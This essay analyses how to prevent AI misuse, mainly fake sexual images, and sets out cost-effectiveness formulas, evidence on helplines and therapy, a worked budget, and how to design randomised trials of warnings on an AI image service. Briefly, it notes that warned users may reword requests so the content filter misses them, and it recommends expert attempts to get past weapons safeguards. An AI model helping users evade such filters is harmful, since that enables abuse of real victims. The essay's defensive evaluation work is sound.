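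The school must still tell the police where the law requires it, and the police can divert the case with these conditions attached. Prosecution is easier to justify if he does it again after the first response, demands money, or picks a much younger child.

### How removal prevents the next offence

Once a hotline confirms and hashes an image, participating platforms block attempts to repost it. This response to one person's crime is also primary prevention, because it makes offending harder for others. The IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes of criminal images, according to its *All-time hash data*. Developers can also filter training data with such a list.

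Hashes do little against new fakes. To help prevent those, removal services would need to pass on how people made the images. A victim sometimes knows which app the perpetrator used, and a school's contact person or the police may find out. A helpline could record the app without the victim's name, then tell the developer, the app store and the payment firm if the same app keeps coming up. Offenders in treatment could say which warnings they ignored and where they went after an AI tool refused a request, as arrested men did when the Lucy Faithfull Foundation wrote its warnings.

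All of this depends on platforms removing a reported picture for all users. When a platform hides it only from the woman who reported it, nobody blocks the next upload, and she may find out from a friend that the picture is still online.

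## Dividing a budget and testing the result

A company, charity or government that wants to prevent AI misuse can't pay for every warning, lesson, therapy place and removal service. A measure's tier shows when it acts, but not how much harm it prevents for the money. A short formula puts measures from different tiers on the same scale:

harm prevented per dollar = people reached × effect on behaviour × share not displaced × harm per act ÷ cost

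The first term counts people, so showing someone a warning 30 times counts as reaching one person. The second term, the effect, is the drop in the share of those people who go on to act. The third term excludes anyone who stops here but does the same thing elsewhere. If each person would act many times, the harm has to be multiplied by the number of acts.

Because the terms multiply, one weak term can make a measure ineffective even if it does well on the others. For example, a warning that a million people see prevents nothing if everyone it stops switches to another app.

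### Small effects on many people

Geoffrey Rose, the epidemiologist behind the prevention paradox, argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for about half of all cases, while mothers of 40 and over accounted for 13%.

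The same can happen with fake nudes. Suppose a country has a million teenagers and 1% of them make a fake each year. A lesson that prevents one in ten of those fakes would prevent 1,000 a year. Suppose schools also know of 500 pupils who have already made one, and a fifth of them would do it again. Even a perfect programme for those 500 would prevent only 100.

Rose's argument fails when a few people do most of the harm. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, concludes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases come from that group. If the same country has 200 committed offenders who each make 500 images a year, stopping two of them prevents as many images as the lesson does.

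Rose also warned that when each person gains very little, a very small risk can cancel the gain. He cited a trial of a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. If the lesson on fake nudes led one pupil in 1,000 to try an app they would otherwise never have heard of, it would add 1,000 fakes and cancel its benefit.

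### What cost-benefit studies have found

The existing studies can't be used to rank the tiers because nearly all of them concern one tier. Of the 17 economic evaluations in *Economic Evaluation of Prevention Interventions for Child Sexual Exploitation*, 14 cover tertiary prevention. Two cover primary prevention, but they measured only the programmes' cost, $22 to $23 per participant. None is purely about secondary prevention, the tier that includes warnings and most anonymous help.

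The review calls the results promising throughout, but some depend heavily on assumptions. In one Australian study of therapy for imprisoned child abusers, the estimates ranged from a loss of $11,098 to a gain of $64,598 per prisoner, depending on how well the researchers assumed the therapy worked and what value they put on victims' suffering.

The most impressive figure is for multisystemic therapy, an intensive programme that works with a young offender's family and community. Over nearly nine years, it saved taxpayers and victims about $58 for every dollar spent. The estimate comes from a trial with 24 young offenders in each group, whose later crimes were expensive. The therapy cost $15,277 per person. If a city gave it to 100 boys, of whom only five would otherwise commit another recorded sexual offence, it would spend about $1.5 million to prevent at most five offences, or more than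 $300,000 each.

That is more than the usual estimates of the cost of one case of child sexual abuse. *Opening the Discussion on the Costs of Pedophilic Disorder* cites American lifetime figures of $74,691 to $282,734 per survivor. British estimates per incident are much lower, partly because they leave out effects that last for decades. *An Economic Evaluation of the Impact of Using Rapport-Based Interviewing Approaches* uses £39,360 for a rape and £6,520 for other sexual offences.

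Nobody has published a comparable figure for an AI-made image. The nearest estimate is for abuse that happens entirely online. *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders* (Giles, Alison and colleagues, 2024) puts the lifetime cost of this abuse in Britain at £7.4 million, counting only offences reported to the police, and also gives estimates that allow for undetected offences. The total therefore depends on guesses about how much abuse the police miss as well as on the harm per victim.

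Circles of Support and Accountability, which began in Canada, has better evidence than most tertiary programmes. Four to six volunteers, advised by professionals, meet a released sex offender regularly for about a year. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Circles of Support and Accountability* estimates a cost of $4,787 per person and benefits of $3.88 for every dollar spent, with an 88% chance that the benefits exceed the costs.

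WSIPP's estimate draws on two Canadian studies and the early results of a randomised trial in Minnesota. At that point the trial had 31 men in each group, and only one man, in the comparison group, had been rearrested for a new sex offence. WSIPP reduced the pooled effects to allow for weak evidence. The full trial had 50 men in each group. Crimbrary's *Can Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) Significantly Reduce Sexual Recidivism* (2018) reports that the programme cut the risk of rearrest for a new sex offence by 88%, but a few arrests determine the result in groups that small.

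The evidence on helplines is thinner. *A public health approach to tackling child sexual abuse* (2024), by the British research institute NatCen, estimates that the Stop It Now helpline in Britain and Ireland cost £355,000 in 2011–12 and saved taxpayers at least £425,000 a year. NatCen warns that its method needs more work before anyone can rely on the figure. A simpler check is the number of offences the helpline would have to prevent to cover its cost, which is about nine rapes or 54 other sexual offences a year at the British cost per incident.

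A helpline's prevention tier depends on who calls. Among British callers worried about themselves, 18% had not yet acted on their feelings, compared with 52% of Dutch callers. NatCen suggests that Dutch television advertising and stricter confidentiality rules may explain the difference. If so, advertising could move a helpline's work from tertiary to secondary prevention without changing what the staff do.

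Better evidence may come from Prevention Global, a research project with $10.3 million from the Oak Foundation. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Stop It Now chosen as part of flagship global research project*, the project will evaluate the Stop It Now helpline and its online self-help material.

### A worked budget

Suppose a company with an image generator wants to compare what $100,000 would achieve on each of four measures. The table's unit of harm is one sexual image of a real person. Most entries are assumptions, and the rest come from the studies above and in earlier sections.

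| Measure | People reached | Fall in share who go on | Share not displaced | Harm per person who goes on | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on the company's service | 100,000 (assumed) | 17 points | 30% (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 5,100 |
| Anonymous therapy | 100 (assumed) | 15 points (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100 (assumed) | 1,500 |
| Circles for released offenders | 21 | 5 points (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) | 1,050 |
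| School lessons | 4,400 | 0.66 points | 100% (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 29 |

The 17 points come from *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, a decoy-site experiment in which 60% of men continued without a warning and 43% with one. Among 100,000 people, that means 17,000 fewer would continue, before accounting for displacement. The lessons figure comes from applying the odds ratio of 0.83 from the adolescent trials to a group of pupils in which 4% would otherwise make a fake. The 1,000 for circles is a value judgement that one in-person assault on a child is equal to 1,000 images.

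The warning ranks first, but several assumptions could reverse that. If more than about 91% of the people it stops go elsewhere, therapy ranks higher. The 17-point fall is also uncertain because the comparison included only 102 unwarned and 177 warned men. The true fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points, and at 5 points the warning only ties with therapy. Prichard and colleagues tested therapeutic messages and legal threats and found larger falls, of 26 to 38 points, but their experiment also measured a single click.

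The most doubtful entry is the harm per person who tries again, because an AI company refuses the request with or without a warning. If fewer than about three in ten of those people would get an image, therapy is the better use of the budget. Therapy's figures are no more certain, because the Prevent It trial lost so many participants that the true effect could be zero.

Warnings also lead some people to seek help, though the estimated benefit depends on which service's data one uses. At the rates Scanlan and colleagues found on Pornhub, the company's warnings would bring only two or three helpline contacts. Even if each contact stopped someone who would have made 100 images, that would prevent about 240, far fewer than the 5,100 from deterrence.

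The rate was much higher on Ahmia, a dark-web search engine that blocks searches for abuse images and shows a link to the ReDirection self-help course. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the researchers redesigned the warning page in September 2025, 15.7% of warnings led to a click on a help link, or about 15,700 clicks per 100,000 warnings. If one click in 300 led to someone stopping for good, help would prevent as much as deterrence does in the table. But one person can click many times, and people who search on the dark web may differ greatly from an image generator's users, so a company should measure its own rate before deciding how much to spend on help.

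The table's last column is also an average, while a budget depends on what the next dollar buys. Only 100,000 people trigger the warning, so spending a second $100,000 on it would add almost nothing. Therapy runs out of volunteers, as Prevent It's slow recruitment showed, and helplines run out of staff. NatCen found that Stop It Now missed about 2,200 calls a month in 2013–14, so sending it more callers without paying for more staff would mostly have added missed calls.

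With $400,000, the company might spend $100,000 on the warning and $150,000 on therapy and helpline staff. It could put $50,000 into school lessons, despite their low score, because they reach pupils who use other companies' nudify apps and will never see the company's warning. The remaining $100,000 should pay for a trial that measures displacement and the size of the warning's effect, since the ranking depends on both. Circles make more sense for a prison service, which knows who is about to be released.

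### Fraud and weapons

Fraud is easier to put into the formula because its harm can be measured in money. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with a scam, and a refusal with a warning makes 1,000 of them give up on that chatbot. If 95% of those 1,000 use another tool instead, the warning prevents 50 scams of $5,000 each, saving $250,000. Suppose also that banks delay suspicious payments by a day, which stops 400 transfers of $5,000 each, but thieves get a quarter of that money by another route. The delay saves $1.5 million. The warning would save as much only if no more than 70% of the 1,000 switched tools. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a funder should compare the AI company's safeguards with measures that don't involve AI.

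The formula stops being useful for ranking when it is applied to weapons. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon that could do $10 billion of harm, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a safeguard halves that chance. The expected benefit is $5 million a year. If the chance is instead one in ten million, the benefit is $5,000 a year. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and a careful trial of warnings won't help settle it.

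The average effect on users can also mislead when the misuse involves weapons. A warning that turns away 99 curious people out of 100 prevents no harm if the hundredth was the only one with the skill to cause it. One successful attack may do more harm than the rest of the budget could prevent, so a company should treat strong safeguards against weapons as a fixed requirement and test them by having experts try to get past them. It should use the formula to divide only the remaining money.

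### A trial on an AI service

Suppose the company already refuses requests for sexual images of children or of people who haven't agreed, and wants to know whether adding a warning reduces repeat requests. It randomly assigns each account, at its first refused request, to get the refusal alone or with a warning. It then counts how many accounts in each group make another such request within 30 days.

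The company should randomise by account because one person may use the service many times. Ó Ciardha and colleagues could not do this because Ahmia keeps no record of who its users are. For 70 days they rotated through nine messages, showing one per day, and every tenth day they showed a random mixture. The random days gave good evidence about which wording gets more clicks, but the researchers couldn't follow anyone who saw a message to find out what they did next.

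Their results also show why clicks are the wrong outcome to measure. The share of warnings that led to a click nearly doubled, from 8.7% to 15.7%, while the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change (odds ratio 0.92, margin of error 0.75 to 1.13). Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures on Ahmia had already achieved most of the possible reduction. The messages may also have deterred some people without the study detecting it. But a company that judged its warning by clicks would have considered it a great success without knowing whether anyone had stopped.

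The researchers changed the page's layout as well as its wording, and even a neutral message on the new page got clicks on 12.2% of displays, so roughly half of the improvement probably came from the layout. A message about the harm to children got the most clicks, although warnings about harm had done worst at turning men back from the decoy site. Different messages may therefore work best for persuading people to look for help and for persuading them to stop.

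Ó Ciardha and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Umbach and others that examined a new version of Google's warning in several countries. People triggered the warning again less often in the same session, and calls to helplines rose in five countries. Counting repeat attempts is better than counting clicks, but a session may last only minutes, so this measure can miss someone who comes back the next day.

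If the company's trial includes a pause, both groups must face the same one, so that nobody mistakes the pause's effect for the warning's. Reviewers who confirm the repeat attempts shouldn't know which group a person was in.

The company needs to check for displacement in several ways. One is to count how many people in each group stop using the service, since a warning that drives them to a competitor would otherwise look like a success. Takano and colleagues ran a version of this check in Japan. Warned and unwarned players both used the chat functions on between five and six days in the two weeks after they were flagged, so the fall in rule-breaking among women did not come from women leaving.

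The company can also look for second accounts and ask other companies, through a scheme such as Lantern, how many people from each group they have flagged. Those companies need only a coded version of each email address and shouldn't learn which group anyone was in. If the warned group has 58 fewer people who try again on the company's service but 40 more who are flagged elsewhere, the real gain is at most 18. It could be smaller, because many offenders will use a different email address or a model on their own computer.

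Some prevention programmes, such as the Safe Dates booster, make things worse. *Victimization and Perpetration of Sexual Violence in College Men* describes a review that found many programmes ineffective and some harmful. The company should therefore track complaints, victims who received a warning by mistake, signs of suicidal thoughts and any rise in the severity of later requests. Outside reviewers should check these figures during the trial and be able to stop it under rules written in advance.

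### Whether it's fair to leave a group without a warning

The company would still refuse the unwarned group's requests, report abuse images and act on signs that a child is in danger. The group would miss only the warning message, which nobody has shown to work on an AI service. If the company already warns everyone, it can compare two versions of the warning or give half of its users an extra step, such as a direct transfer to a counsellor. It can also introduce a new warning gradually, in random order, so that everyone eventually gets it.

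Consent is harder because asking people to join a trial of warnings for abusive requests would change how they behave. The Japanese company had told players in its terms that it might use their data for research, and the University of Tokyo's ethics committee decided that the analysis fell outside its review because the analysis didn't affect players. That is a weak precedent for a trial that involves suspected crimes. An AI company should ask an independent committee to approve the plan beforehand, publish the plan, and share only the minimum data with researchers.

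### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, a common formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who try again in the two groups. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,450 people per group. Detecting a fall half that size, from 20% to 18%, takes about 6,000 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

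A service that warns 100,000 people a year could enrol 2,900 in under two weeks and have its main result about a month later, whereas therapy trials take years. But if only a tenth of the people who move elsewhere can be traced, the displacement check will need far more than 2,900 people to produce a clear result.

In a trial where each school has 100 pupils, correcting for the similarity of pupils within a school roughly triples the sample needed, if the correlation is again 0.02. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% would then take about 4,300 pupils, or 44 schools, in each group.

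Making a fake is much rarer than that. Researchers would need about 335 schools in each group to detect a fall from 4% to 3.3%, which is roughly what the adolescent trials suggest a lesson could achieve. Few funders will pay for a trial that large. A more realistic plan is to run the same trial in several countries and pool the results, or to also measure a more common behaviour, such as forwarding a fake.

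### How a trial can mislead

| Problem | Effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company counts sessions instead of people | Someone who opens a new session looks like a person who stopped | Count accounts and link duplicates |
| Warned people learn to word requests so that the filter misses them | The warning looks better than it is | Run a newer filter over both groups' requests at the end |
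| People in the unwarned group hear about the warning from friends | The warning looks worse than it is | Randomise whole regions or groups of friends |
| Researchers test eight messages and report the best | Even if all eight are useless, the chance that at least one looks effective is about a third | Choose the main comparison in advance |
| Researchers check the results daily and stop when they look good | A chance difference looks real | Fix the number of people and the end date beforehand |
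| The company publishes only trials that worked | Other companies copy measures that usually fail | Register every trial and publish every result |

The filter problem is the hardest to fix. Takano and colleagues could count only the violations that moderators found, and skilled groomers avoid detection. An AI company can likewise count only the misuse it detects, so its trial will be most reliable for opportunists, who have little reason to disguise a request, and least reliable for committed offenders.

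An average can also hide which groups benefit, as it would have in Japan, where only women clearly benefited. Before the trial, the company should decide which groups it will examine separately, such as teenagers and people with a previous violation, and enrol enough people from each to measure the effect.

Thirty days is long enough to show whether a warning has an effect, but not whether the effect lasts. Most of GlobalConsent's benefit had disappeared within a year. The company should count repeat attempts again after three months and after a year, and keep the original groups separate until then, even if the first result is so good that everyone wants the warning immediately. If the monitors decide that waiting would be wrong, the company can warn everybody, but it won't learn how long the effect would have lasted.
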